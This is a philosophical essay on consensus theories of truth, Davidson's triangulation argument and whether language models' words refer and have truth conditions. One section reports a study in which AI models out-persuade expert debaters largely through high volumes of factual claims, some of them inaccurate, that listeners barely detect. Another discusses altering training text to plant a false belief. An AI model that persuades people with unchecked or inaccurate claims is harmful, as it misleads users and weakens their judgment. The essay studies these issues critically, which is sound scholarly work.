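In the early 1980s, Putnam replaced the end of inquiry with ideal conditions for judging the claim at hand. On his view, a claim is true if it would be rationally acceptable to someone in those conditions. He compared them to frictionless planes, which physicists never find but can approach. For the patient who died, ideal conditions might include a doctor at her bedside with the right tests, so the missing notes would no longer matter. But Putnam needs to explain what makes conditions ideal. If they are the conditions in which people would judge correctly, he is using truth to explain truth. The account also has trouble with some claims. "Nobody ever examined this patient properly" may be true, but it would have been false if somebody had examined her properly. Putnam later gave up the view.

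In the 1970s, Habermas added a requirement of fairness. He held that a claim to truth is good if people could agree to it in a discussion that anyone may join, in which anyone may question anything, and in which only the better argument influences the participants. This excludes agreement that a company has bought or a government has compelled, but not agreement based on honest ignorance. A perfectly fair discussion in 2006 among people who had only the 29 case reports behind the FDA alert might have ended in agreement that the combination was dangerous. Habermas could also require the participants to have all the relevant evidence, but he would then face Putnam's difficulty of saying what the ideal includes. He later separated truth from ideal agreement.

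All three accounts explain why a majority can be wrong better than a theory of actual agreement does, because they appeal to ideal agreement instead. But no community has finished inquiring or held the discussion Habermas describes, so if truth consists in ideal agreement, it doesn't consist in our actual practice. A defender can say that the ideal extends our practice, but it is hard to say how without mentioning what the participants are trying to get right.

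### A consensus theory for language models

Arai and Tsugawa propose a much less idealised consensus theory, specifically for language models. They argue that a model can be connected to the world only through its training text, the human ratings used in preference training, and what users write to it. People can change all three at will, so nothing guarantees that the model's internal states represent the world. Since a text-only model also has no senses, Arai and Tsugawa think that a correspondence theory of truth would not apply to it.

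To illustrate this, they imagine replacing every instance of the sentence "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored". They say the model would probably come to believe that apples are rainbow-colored.

On Arai and Tsugawa's view, only the public exchange between models and people remains. They treat a low rating from the human raters in preference training as a sanction, much as Brandom treats a listener's rebuke. They hold that this feedback grounds the correctness of a model's sentences, and that truth is established in the interaction.

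The apple example doesn't support this conclusion, because it is naturally described as somebody training a model to say something false. Arai and Tsugawa come close to saying this themselves when they write that people can easily distort the truths that reach a model. If the altered text and the raters who approved of it determined the truth, there would be nothing to distort. A child who had only ever read doctored books might also believe that apples are rainbow-coloured, but the books wouldn't change the colour of apples.

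The experiment, which nobody ran, might not even produce the belief. Changing one sentence would leave all the other mentions of red apples in the text, along with the passages about real rainbows. To remove the conflict, the editor would have to change "red" to "rainbow-colored" throughout and find another word for the colours of rainbows. The model might then have learned a language in which "rainbow-colored" means red, and its sentence about apples would be true because apples would still be red.

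The premise about alteration also proves too much. If a technician recalibrates a thermometer to read five degrees low, we conclude that its readings are wrong, not that they have no relation to temperature. The relation depends on whether the readings vary with the temperature when nobody interferes, and Arai and Tsugawa don't show that ordinary training text fails to vary with the world in this way. They also restrict the argument to text-only models. A model that receives photographs of apples has another source of information about their colour, although people can alter photographs too.

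Their theory better fits a different standard, which is whether an output is one the developer wants. Raters' verdicts can make it one, just as the editors' decisions put an item in UpToDate's category D. Raters may have good reasons to prefer a polite, hedged answer to a blunt one when both are true. But those reasons make their verdicts a ground for whether producing an output is correct, not for whether what it says is true.

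Arai and Tsugawa add that models can now rate each other's outputs without human involvement. This is a difficulty for the practice view, because if sanctions between models can establish truth, human practice is not necessary for it. It also makes the apple problem worse. A judging model trained on the same altered text would approve the claim that apples are rainbow-coloured, and the two models would agree completely. Anyone who calls that agreement mistaken has to appeal to something outside it.

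### Agreement produced by persuasion

Even if agreement doesn't make a claim true, it might be good evidence of truth, depending on what produced it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four persuasion experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants in the UK rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

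The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the positions and did about eight hours of paid research. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI models raised it by 4.6 points more. In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still raised agreement by 4.1 points less than the AI did.

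The difference disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly a debater's length and speed. Normally it averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, whereas the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims in each conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75 per cent. This is evidence against the idea that people were responding mainly to accuracy, but it doesn't prove that the claims were what persuaded them, because there were only 13 averages and the limits changed length, speed and number of claims together.

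Participants were also poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' impression that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so high persuasiveness does not imply low accuracy either.

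Agreement is evidence for a claim only to the extent that people are more likely to agree if the claim is true. Suppose 60 people in 100 would accept it after a conversation if it were true, and 20 if it were false. Learning that someone has accepted it should then triple our odds that it is true. If 60 would accept it in either case, we learn nothing from their acceptance. The experiments didn't measure these two rates, and policy positions involve values as well as facts. But if audiences can barely distinguish accurate claims from inaccurate ones, the rates may be close for the factual claims a persuader makes while arguing for a position.

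A consensus theorist can reply that this kind of agreement never mattered. Habermas would not count agreement reached in a discussion where one side writes five times as much as the other, who has no time to check any of it. Peirce would wait to see whether the agreement lasted, and most of it did not. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human conversations from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

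The reply succeeds as a defence of the idealised theories, but it leaves actual agreement with very little authority. Nor does the fading of a persuasive effect show that the persuasion was bad, because people also forget sound arguments. The theorist still has to say what a fair discussion would include. Equal speed and length would not be enough, since listeners can also miss the errors of a slow, brief speaker. The participants would need time and the means to check what they are told. Checking is part of the practice of giving reasons, as Rorty would insist, but when a participant looks up how many patients had serotonin syndrome, neither she nor the group she reports to can choose the number she finds.

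### When models change the practice

The wider practice, with its journals, reviewers and regulators, might still correct what single conversations get wrong. But that practice now contains a good deal of text that models wrote. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) collects estimates that authors used language models on at least 13.5 per cent of biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and that models may have substantially modified between 6.5 and 16.9 per cent of the text of peer reviews at several AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The figure for reviews matters most here because it is reviewers' job to demand reasons.

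Liapis and Panagopoulos describe how a model's formulation can become normal as people read it, reuse it and keep it in documents, until it is part of the ordinary way of talking about a subject. This can happen even if no developer trains another model on the result. Liapis and Panagopoulos argue that the people who have authority increasingly choose among formulations that models have supplied, but they don't claim that a model's output has authority of its own.

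Doctors who read thousands of machine-written summaries might start to call any drug pair with a printed warning "dangerous". The word would then have a new meaning, and "triptans and SSRIs are a dangerous combination" could become true without any change in patients. Or doctors might keep the old meaning and come to believe that the risk is high, in which case they would be wrong if it is low. A theory that equates truth with actual agreement can't distinguish these cases, because doctors end up agreeing to the same sentence in both.

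The change also weakens agreement as evidence. Twenty papers that repeat one model's summary of the triptan literature are not twenty independent judgments, and a reviewer who asks the same model whether the summary is fair adds little independent evidence. Peirce expected inquiry to correct errors in the long run, but it can't do so if each generation of inquirers inherits an error along with the means of checking that missed it.

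But people have always copied from each other, and they have sometimes found the copied mistakes anyway. The FDA's alert had been in place for twelve years when Orlova and colleagues published their search of the health records. Some of the doctors who wrote those records must have known about the alert, and the search still found evidence against it.

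## Whether a learner needs other speakers to have the idea of error

A researcher who looks for a mistake that a whole profession has copied must already understand that beliefs can be false. Donald Davidson argued that nobody could understand this without having talked to someone else, and that a creature that didn't understand it would have no beliefs. If he was right, a learner that learned only from the world, without other speakers, could not hold false beliefs the way a doctor can, however often its plans failed.

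Davidson required less than the practice view usually does. He thought that speakers must be able to interpret each other, but not that they must follow the same rules or even use words in the same way. He also thought that a creature's having beliefs at all depends on other people, though how things are determines which of those beliefs are true.

### The argument from error

Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, reconstructs an argument that Davidson first gave in 1982. Slightly simplified, it runs:

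1. To have beliefs, a creature must have the concept of belief.
2. To have the concept of belief, it must have the concept of error, because a belief is something that can be false.
3. A creature has the concept of error only if that concept has some use in its experience and behaviour.
4. The concept has such a use only if the creature is, or has been, in communication with another speaker.
5. So only a creature that has communicated with another speaker can have beliefs.

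Suppose Ana thinks there is a coin in her pocket and is surprised to find the pocket empty. According to Davidson, her surprise involves realising that her earlier belief was false, so she must have the idea that the world can differ from her beliefs about it.

The third premise is a version of a demand that goes back to Kant. It makes little sense to credit a creature with a concept that it could never have grounds to apply. Communication provides such grounds, as Ludwig (2020) illustrates with an example in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*. Suppose Ben looks at a hedgehog and says "rabbit". Ana could conclude that he uses the word for hedgehogs, but he has always used it for rabbits, and he can't see the animal's head from where he is standing. It is simpler to suppose that he has made a mistake, so Ana needs the concept of error to make sense of him.

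This shows that communication is enough to give the concept a use. The fourth premise is that nothing else would be enough, and for this Davidson relied on an analogy. A man bolted to the ground can see which direction a tree is in but can't work out how far away it is. If he could move, he could sight the tree from two places and calculate the distance by triangulation. Davidson thought a lone creature is like the bolted man, because it has only one view of the world and so can't contrast that view with how things are. A second speaker supplies the other view. Davidson offered this analogy in place of a proof in 1982, but in later essays he assumed the premise.

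### A man who turns out to be a tree

Ludwig's main objection is that one person can have two views of the same thing at different times. Suppose Ana thinks she sees a man standing on a hillside. She walks towards him for two minutes and finds a small, withered tree. Her two beliefs don't contradict each other, since one is about the hillside then and the other about the hillside now. But she also believes that men don't turn into trees and that withered trees don't take root in two minutes. She has to give up one of these beliefs, most obviously the belief that she saw a man. She therefore has a use for the concept of error, although nobody has spoken to her.

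Ludwig argues that even if the learner did need somebody else's view, it wouldn't have to be a speaker's. When a dog barks up a tree that the squirrel has already left, we explain its behaviour by saying it believes the squirrel is up there. We attribute a mistake to the dog without sharing a language with it. Davidson doubted such explanations because a dog's behaviour doesn't seem rich enough to support all the connections among our concepts. For example, a person who thinks about a tree knows that trees grow and have roots, but it is hard to say whether the dog does.

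Ludwig replies that this shows only that our words are too precise for the dog's thoughts. He borrows Davidson's own comparison with temperature, which people can measure in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Having two equally good scales doesn't mean there is no temperature. Likewise, several descriptions of the dog's belief may fit equally well. Davidson can't answer that dogs have no beliefs because they have no language, since his argument was supposed to establish that.

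Ludwig also questions the third premise. Having a concept seems to depend on what a creature could do with it, not on what it has done. If so, someone who had never met another person could still have the concept of error, provided she would use it if she met one. Even granting the fourth premise, the argument would then show only that believers must be able to communicate, not that they must have communicated.

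Ludwig acknowledges that the hillside example shows only that a solitary creature could use the concept of error, not that every creature in Ana's position has it. Ana could drop her belief about the man without thinking about beliefs at all. A dog that climbed the same hill might just stop expecting to meet anyone.

### What a thought is about

Davidson also used triangulation to address the problem of which of its many causes a response is a response to. *Triangulation* (2021), a blog post on his argument, quotes his examples of a dog that salivates at the sound of a bell and a child who learns to say "table" when there is a table in front of her. We naturally say that the dog is responding to the bell, though the vibrating air near its ears and the activity in its nerves also cause the response. The child's word likewise has a long chain of causes, some of them inside her eyes and others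 from before the table existed.

Davidson's solution was to add a teacher. The child and the teacher each respond to the table and to each other. The two chains of causes meet at the table, so that is what the child's word is about. Davidson thought that without a second creature there would be no answer to what the word is about, and he insisted that he wasn't describing how an observer finds that answer.

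But the causal chains meet in more than one place. Ludwig imagines two people watching the news who cry out at the same moment. The light in front of the screen caused both cries, but so did the screen, the signal in the cable and the events abroad being reported. If we choose the nearest shared cause, they are exclaiming about light. *Triangulation* raises a further doubt. The teacher picks out tables, rather than patterns of light, because people find it natural to group tables together. A solitary thinker would also find some groupings natural, and it isn't clear why hers couldn't settle which cause her thoughts are about.

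### Verheggen's defence

In a 2016 book with Robert Myers, Claudine Verheggen argues that critics are wrong to treat the two uses of triangulation as separate arguments. Two lions stalking a gazelle respond to it and to each other, but she doesn't think this determines what their thoughts are about, if they have any, because each response could still be to any of many features of the situation. In her view, only creatures that distinguish correct from incorrect responses can settle which things count as the same, and they can do so only by talking to each other. If Verheggen is right, Ana's walk up the hill can't explain how Ana acquired the concept of error, because the story assumes that she already has definite thoughts about a man and a tree.

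Verheggen's example, which Ludwig quotes, is a solitary woman who regularly picks blackberries from a certain bush and one day finds no berries. She may conclude that she had a false belief about the bush, or that she took a wrong turn and this is a different bush. Verheggen says that whichever conclusion she draws will be correct by her own judgment, so she can't draw an objective line between what is right and what seems right to her. If two people pick berries together and disagree about whether this is the same bush, neither can settle the matter alone, so the disagreement forces them to distinguish what is right from what seems right to each of them.

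Ludwig objects that two people can disagree only if they already have thoughts and some idea of being wrong. If we grant these to the pair, we should grant them to the solitary woman, who can then find that new evidence contradicts what she thought. His passing remark that wrong decisions have consequences when people act on them seems more important. Suppose the woman ties a rag to the bush and returns the next day. If she finds the rag but no berries, she hasn't taken a wrong turn. She could still invent a story in which someone moved the rag, but so could two people who agreed with each other.

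Ludwig tests whether company makes a difference by imagining that a physical duplicate of a living person forms by chance on a desert island. He calls her Robin. She seems to build a shelter and look for berries, and she makes noises that sound like English. A duplicate of the original person's best friend, called Friday, forms on the other side of the island. Suppose that some bizarre interpretation fits everything Robin does as well as the natural one, so that her behaviour doesn't determine what she is thinking. A similar interpretation should then fit Friday. When the two meet and seem to argue about a blackberry bush, we should expect the bizarre interpretations to fit together just as the natural ones do. If Robin had no definite thoughts before, it is hard to see how meeting Friday gives her any.

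A similar objection applies to Kripke's community, which had only a finite record of sums, just as the girl did. Verheggen can reply that she never meant to construct thoughts out of behaviour that involves none. But then, as *Triangulation* argues, she assumes that the pair are thinkers and asks how they distinguish being right from being wrong, yet refuses to assume that the solitary woman is a thinker. It is not obvious what justifies the difference.

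### Knowledge without argument

Animals are a less fanciful test case, because many seem to know things without arguing with one another. In his 2002 book *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature*, the philosopher Hilary Kornblith held that knowledge is a natural kind, so we find out what it is by studying cases of it, as chemists found out what water is by studying water rather than the word. Biologists credit animals with knowledge to explain how they feed themselves and protect their young. A plover finds its way back to its nest because it has a reliable way of picking up information about where the nest is, and for Kornblith that is enough for the plover to know where it is.

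Kornblith accepted that people also exchange reasons, but he denied that this exchange is what makes their beliefs knowledge. It is one more influence on what they believe, and its value for knowledge depends on whether it leads them to the truth. A community whose members constantly challenged each other but accepted only horoscopes as reasons would have an active practice of justification but know very little about the future. He also rejected Davidson's first premise, since an animal can change its beliefs in response to evidence without having beliefs about its beliefs.

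Griffin (2018), in *Brandom and the brutes*, makes a similar case against Brandom, who reserves beliefs for creatures that can give and ask for reasons. Griffin points out that very experienced human hunters often can't explain what they are doing, so skill at hunting is different from skill at justifying it. He also describes a study in which researchers trained some honeybees to feed on a platform in the middle of a lake. When these bees danced at the hive to indicate where the food was, no others set out. After the researchers towed the platform to the far shore, the dances sent many bees out to it.

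The biologist who reported the study thought the bees in the hive knew where the lake was and didn't believe there was food on it. In Brandom's terms, these bees recorded the dancers' commitment without taking it on. Bees might instead have a simpler tendency to ignore dances that point to open water, and Griffin says his argument doesn't depend on the more generous interpretation. But the study makes it harder to assume that only language users could keep score.

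Ernest Sosa's distinction between two kinds of knowledge offers a compromise. He compares a belief to an archer's shot, which can hit the target through skill or because a gust of wind corrected a bad aim. **Animal knowledge** is a belief that is true because of the believer's competence, like a shot that hits through skill. **Reflective knowledge** also requires a competent grasp of one's own competence. The plover has animal knowledge of where its nest is. A pharmacist has reflective knowledge of what a label says if she knows that she reads labels well and that the storeroom light is good enough to read by.

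A defender of the practice view could concede that animal knowledge doesn't require other speakers but maintain that reflective knowledge does. However, Sosa's definition of reflective knowledge doesn't mention other people. A hermit can discover that she sees poorly in the evening by walking closer to things she saw from a distance.

Tyler Burge looked at perception, which is more basic than knowledge. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he argued that an animal can perceive things accurately or inaccurately without any concept of accuracy. His main evidence is **perceptual constancy**. As a beetle walks away from a predator, its image on the predator's retina shrinks. If the predator has size constancy, its visual system still represents the beetle as the same size. The perception is accurate if the beetle is that size and inaccurate if it isn't. Burge thought that Davidson, among others,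 had confused what a philosopher needs to explain objectivity with what an animal needs to perceive an objective world.

Constancy also helps with the problem of the dog and the bell, and it does so without a second predator. If very different patterns of light produce the same response whenever the beetle is the same size, then those occasions have the beetle's size in common, not a pattern at the eye. This doesn't exclude more distant causes, such as whatever caused beetles to exist. But the predator leaps at the place where the beetle is now, which gives us a reason to trace the cause no further back than the beetle.

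One of several possible answers for the practice view is that people use the word "accurate" to describe the predator, so the standard is ours. Griffin criticises Brandom for a similar step, from what people need in order to *ascribe* a state to what a creature needs in order to *be* in it. Scientists need a language to describe how a predator sees, but predators could see before there were any scientists.

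A better answer is that inaccuracy isn't in itself a fault. A rabbit that flees from every shadow will usually be wrong about whether there is a fox, but it may live longer than a rabbit that waits to be sure, so survival doesn't supply a norm of accuracy. Burge agreed that accuracy and usefulness differ, but held that accuracy is still a standard for perception because perceiving is a way of representing things. Even if the rabbit fails to meet that standard, nobody has grounds to blame it. Price's third norm, which gives others a reason to object to a false claim, may require speakers even if truth and falsity don't.

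Finally, the defender can say that the practice view was always about claims. A rabbit can't think that serotonin syndrome is common among people who take two drugs, and perhaps nothing could think so without a language. This reply is plausible, but the defender then gives up the strong form of the view by allowing that some representations are correct or incorrect without any practice. The reply also leaves open whether a creature with a language needs other speakers in order to keep using it correctly.

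### Being correctable and knowing that one was wrong

Neither side should accept that something has the concept of error just because it can change after a mistake. A shopkeeper can correct a faulty scale by turning a screw, but the scale understands nothing. A heating system corrects itself by comparing a room's temperature with a target and turning the boiler on or off. Engineers call the difference between the two temperatures the "error", but the system doesn't take an earlier belief to have been false.

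Verheggen's example of the blackberry bush suggests a more demanding test. If the bush is empty because a bird ate the berries, the woman was right yesterday and only needs to update her beliefs. If she misremembered which bush had berries, she was wrong yesterday and should also doubt anything she concluded from that memory. A creature that only replaced yesterday's record with today's would treat the two cases alike. If a creature treated them differently, we would have some reason to say that it distinguishes a change in the world from its own mistake.

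Training can correct a text-only language model by adjusting its network to predict text better, much as the shopkeeper adjusts the scale. This doesn't require the network to represent its earlier prediction as wrong. In conversation, the model can respond differently to a user who says a drug label has changed than to one who says the model misquoted the label. It can also ask whether a user who calls an antidepressant a triptan has confused two drugs or mistyped a name. Davidson thought these uses gave the concept of error its point, though the model may only be reproducing how people write about mistakes.

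Davidson would probably still have excluded the model, because he required speakers to respond to each other and to something in their shared surroundings, and the model and its user share only text. But the people watching the news had only a screen, and they could still talk about events abroad. The model can't walk up the hill to look, however, so when two users give it conflicting reports, it can only check them against what people have written.

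A model that can act is in a different position. Suppose it is repairing a program that crashes. It predicts that changing a date format will stop the crash, makes the change, runs the program and gets the same crash. It then withdraws its diagnosis, restores the old format, drops a second change that depended on the first and looks for the fault elsewhere. Like Ana on the hillside, it has compared two views of one thing at different times, and it couldn't choose what the second would show.

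Verheggen could say that whatever the agent concludes will be right by its own standards, because the crash doesn't determine what went wrong. The diagnosis may have been false, or the computer may still be running the old version of the program. But the agent can test whether the new version is running by adding a line that prints a message and seeing whether the message appears. It could misinterpret the result, but so could two programmers working together. A simpler agent that tried random changes until the crashes stopped would be just as correctable, but we would have no reason to think it had the concept of error.

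For Kornblith, the important question would be whether the agent reliably forms true beliefs that guide its actions, not whether it can defend them. Davidson's defenders can fairly reply that this agent is a poor test of their view, because it learned the word "wrong" from the writing of people who did communicate. Their reply shows that the agent's use of the word originated in communication. To test whether communication is *necessary* for the concept of error, we would need an agent that had learned entirely from its own actions, without any human text. But we would then have to interpret its internal states without the help of its words, which would make it much harder to tell whether it had the concept.

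### Truths that people could not express

If such an agent could have beliefs, some of them might be true but impossible to put into any human language. Davidson (1974) argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that we can't make sense of a complete failure of translation. A conceptual scheme is supposed to be a way of organising experience or describing reality, and Davidson identified schemes with sets of languages that speakers can translate into one another. A wholly alien scheme would therefore belong to a language we couldn't translate at all, and Davidson asked what could show that it was a language.

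One suggestion is that the alien scheme organises the world in its own way. Davidson pointed out that organising a closet means arranging the things in it. To say that the aliens organise the world differently, we would have to identify some of the things they organise, and that would give us a start on translating what they say. Another suggestion is that their language fits all the possible evidence. For Davidson, this adds nothing to saying that what they hold is true, so the alien scheme would be "largely true but not translatable".

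Davidson then argued that we can't understand truth in a language apart from translation. Following Tarski's pattern for stating truth conditions, we say in English that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The second half translates the German sentence, and without a translation we would have nothing to put there. Davidson also considered a case in which we can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. He replied that we would have to ask how we knew that the Saturnians were translating anything.

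Partial failures of translation are easier to understand, because we can describe them against a background of success. If a friend with good eyesight looks at a ketch and calls it a yawl, he probably uses the word "yawl" differently from us. We can conclude this only by assuming that he is right about most other things, including that there is a boat. Lepore (1998), in *Conceptual schemes*, connects this assumption to Davidson's view that causes help fix what beliefs are about. If causes do this, other people's beliefs can't be mostly false or differ very much from ours.

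The argument from Tarski's pattern seems to prove too much. It shows that we can't state the truth condition of a sentence we can't translate, but not that the sentence has none. The philosopher Thomas Nagel illustrated this by imagining a world whose people all stop developing mentally at nine. One of them might suspect that there are truths none of them could ever understand. By Davidson's reasoning the suspicion would make no sense, yet it would be correct, since they could never understand general relativity.

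Davidson could correctly answer that the failure is only partial, since adults can translate most of what the nine-year-olds say. But a partial failure is enough for the question about learners. An agent might share a great deal with us and also sort things into a category for which English has no word. If people could find out what determined which things belonged to the category, they could add a word for it. But if that depended on thousands of conditions at once, they might be able to name the category without ever learning to apply it.

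Two recent papers apply Davidson's argument to models that already use human language. One of them, Denson's *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, responds to M. Beatrice Fazi, a philosopher of computation who argued that a language model doesn't refer to the world outside it but constructs "a world within", made up of its internal representations and the relations between them. Denson objects that this world within would be an alien conceptual scheme of the kind Davidson rejected. When readers notice that a model has invented a citation, they can call this an error only because they take most of its text to be about the same things they talk about. Denson doesn't think the model believes anything. He holds that the beliefs of the people who wrote its training text connect its output as a whole to the world, rather than each sentence separately.

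Fazi, in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, replies that an invented citation is an error only from a human point of view. She says that for the model, outputs are true insofar as they cohere with its own representations. She also says that people and machines exchange text without necessarily exchanging its meaning. She therefore counts three worlds: the machines', the humans' and one that they share. She denies that this makes her a relativist. Her case rests on people and machines having no common ground in experience, not on a failure of translation.

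Denson is right that we can't identify errors without interpreting the text as being about something, but this doesn't show that the model shares our world. He mentions a well-known thought experiment in which waves leave marks on a beach that spell out lines of verse. If the marks instead spelled out "Paris is in Spain", readers could call the sentence false even though the sea has no beliefs about Paris.

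Fazi's standard has a different problem. A model may cite a paper in one conversation and deny in another that the paper exists, and each answer may fit its representations well enough for the model to produce it. If both answers are true for the model, truth no longer excludes anything. Her claim that errors belong to human readers is also hard to maintain for a model that acts. If the agent repairing the program calls an invented function, the program will crash before any person reads the code. Fazi could say that the crash is a failure only because somebody wanted the program to run, but the crash also contradicts the agent's own prediction that it would run.

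## What gives a model's sentences truth conditions

When readers call a sentence in the sand false, they may be judging only their own reading of the marks. The same may be true when they call a language model's sentence false. Suppose a model writes "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Kurt Gödel, not the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, published that proof in 1931. But the model's sentence is false only if it means something, and in particular only if the word "Peano" in it refers to Peano.

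Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two ways a sentence containing the name "Peano" might appear. At a picnic, ants crawling through sand leave a trail that spells out the sentence. At the same moment, Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends it in a text message. Luke has said something false about Peano, but the ants have said nothing, although anyone can read their trail as if they had.

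### Names with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen think a model may be more like Luke than like the ants. In their example, Luke has read only one line about Peano, which mistakenly credits him with the proof. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano therefore fits Gödel, and he couldn't tell the two men apart. If a name referred to whoever fit the speaker's beliefs, Luke's message would be about Gödel and true. The message is false, so something other than his beliefs must connect his use of the name to Peano.

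Kripke proposed that the connection is a chain of use. Parents name a baby, other people pick up the name from them, and each new speaker uses it for the same person as the speaker before. Luke is at the end of a chain that runs back through the article to Peano. Hilary Putnam made a similar point about words for kinds of thing. He imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers is XYZ, a substance other than H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both had the same beliefs about what they called "water", yet each group was talking about the liquid on its own planet. Speakers can also rely on living experts, so someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false if she calls an elm a beech.

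If reference doesn't depend on a speaker's beliefs or experience, a model can lack both and still refer. People were using the words in its training data to refer to things long before the training began. So if the model belongs to the community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano, its use of the name refers to him. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that models do belong, but they offer the case of Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns language only through a text screen connected to his brain. Most people would accept that Izzy could write something false about Peano. The example is persuasive partly because Izzy is a human being who can mean what he writes, and whether a model can mean anything is the point in dispute.

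On this account, human practice gives the sentence its meaning. Without people who used the name, the model's string would have no truth condition. But people's agreement doesn't decide whether Peano met that condition. Kripke noted that many people know Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms for arithmetic, which Kripke had heard were really Richard Dedekind's discovery. If so, these people are all wrong about Peano, rather than right about Dedekind, because the name they share refers to Peano.

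Practice can change what a name stands for. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland and came to name the island through a traveller's misunderstanding. If "Peano" came to name Gödel in the same way, the sentence about the proof would become true, but only because its meaning had changed. The same could happen to the claim about a "dangerous" drug combination.

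### Whether borrowing a name takes an intention

Kripke held that a name keeps its reference along the chain of speakers only if each new speaker intends to use it as the previous one did. A person who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark lacks this intention, and so is not talking about the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meanings only if their producer has intentions of this kind, and that models have none.

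Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first claim with cases of ambiguity. Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they would naturally take her to be talking about sports equipment, which would make her remark true. Yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that she said something false, because she meant the animal. When a model produces the sentence, no such intention determines which meaning "bat" has. They then extend the argument to every word. Any string of characters could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so a speaker's attitudes must also determine which language she is using.

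Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can't be demanding, since small children refer to things without having any thoughts about reference. They leave open whether models have an undemanding one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that the intention may be implicit. In Sita's case, it is just that her concept of the animal explains why she uses the word. They deny that a model has even this, partly because it encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about.

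That is true only of a token's initial vector. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that each layer of the network updates a token's vector using the tokens around it. The vector for "bat" after "cave" and "wings" will therefore differ from its vector after "pitcher" and "inning". If a model writes the sentence about the window with no context, there may be nothing to settle which kind of bat the sentence is about, but this would make some outputs ambiguous rather than all of them meaningless.

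Hattiangadi and Schoubye also observe that the same kind of network can process protein sequences or the brain activity of a fish, and that nothing in its vectors indicates which. Likewise, nothing in a neuron's firing indicates that it concerns bats. Their observation doesn't count against a causal theory, which locates the difference outside the system, in how its states came about.

One way to avoid the dispute is to explain reference without the intention. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that theories of reference have been modelled too closely on human beings. They suggest that a system can denote the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training. Peano is presumably the source of most of what a model has read under "Peano", including the dates of his life and the titles of his books, so the model's false sentence is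 about him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model telling a customer called Muhammad his credit score would then be talking about the boxer Muhammad Ali. Cappelen and Dever could answer that the customer is the source of the information in this conversation, but they would have to extend their principle from training to information the model receives in use.

### States selected to track something

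Causes alone don't explain error. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but smoke is never mistaken. Ruth Millikan and other philosophers add a history of selection. Suppose a type of brain activity helped frogs survive because it carried information about flies. Carrying that information is then the activity's *function*, and when a drifting seed triggers the activity, the frog misrepresents the seed as a fly.

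In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that some language models meet both conditions. Their training text carries information about the world because the people who wrote it interacted with the world. This link is indirect, but so is most people's link to enriched uranium, which they know about only from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière find the selection in training. The standard for text prediction concerns only text, so a model that continues Luke's article with "Peano" has predicted well. But preference training often uses judges who are told to favour truthful answers, and it strengthens whatever internal states help the model give them. Those states acquire the function of tracking how things are. A model that names Peano when a user asks who proved the theorem has therefore failed at something its training selected it to do.

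Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude from this account that senses and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world, so a model that processes images or controls a robot may still fail to represent it. CLIP, for example, is trained to match pictures with captions. This links one kind of representation to another, but nothing in the training selects for accuracy about the things in the pictures. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that the link between representations and things is the one that matters, but maintains that how models get it is still an unsolved problem.

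One difficulty with the appeal to preference training is that judges reward what they believe to be true. If they had all read Luke's article, training would strengthen states that lead the model to output "Peano". Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that judges are usually right about easy questions, and that this explains why accurate states survive training, just as flies explain the frog's mechanism even though seeds sometimes trigger it.

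The second difficulty seems more serious. A judge must read the answer "Gödel proved it" as English, in which "Gödel" already stands for Gödel, before rewarding it for being true. The reward therefore relies on the sentence's truth condition instead of creating it. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that models depend on people to acquire content, but insist that the content can still be the models' own. That may be right, but content acquired this way depends on human usage as much as an inherited name does.

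### Training or present use

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes that a model gets its functions from what people design, deploy or use it for, rather than from its training. If a company offers a model as a service for answering factual questions, then answering them is its function, even if it was trained only to predict text. The model's components get their functions from what they contribute to this purpose, whether or not anyone knows about them. For example, Roman concrete lasts in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but on this view forming the plates was still the minerals' function, because the Romans wanted concrete that would last.

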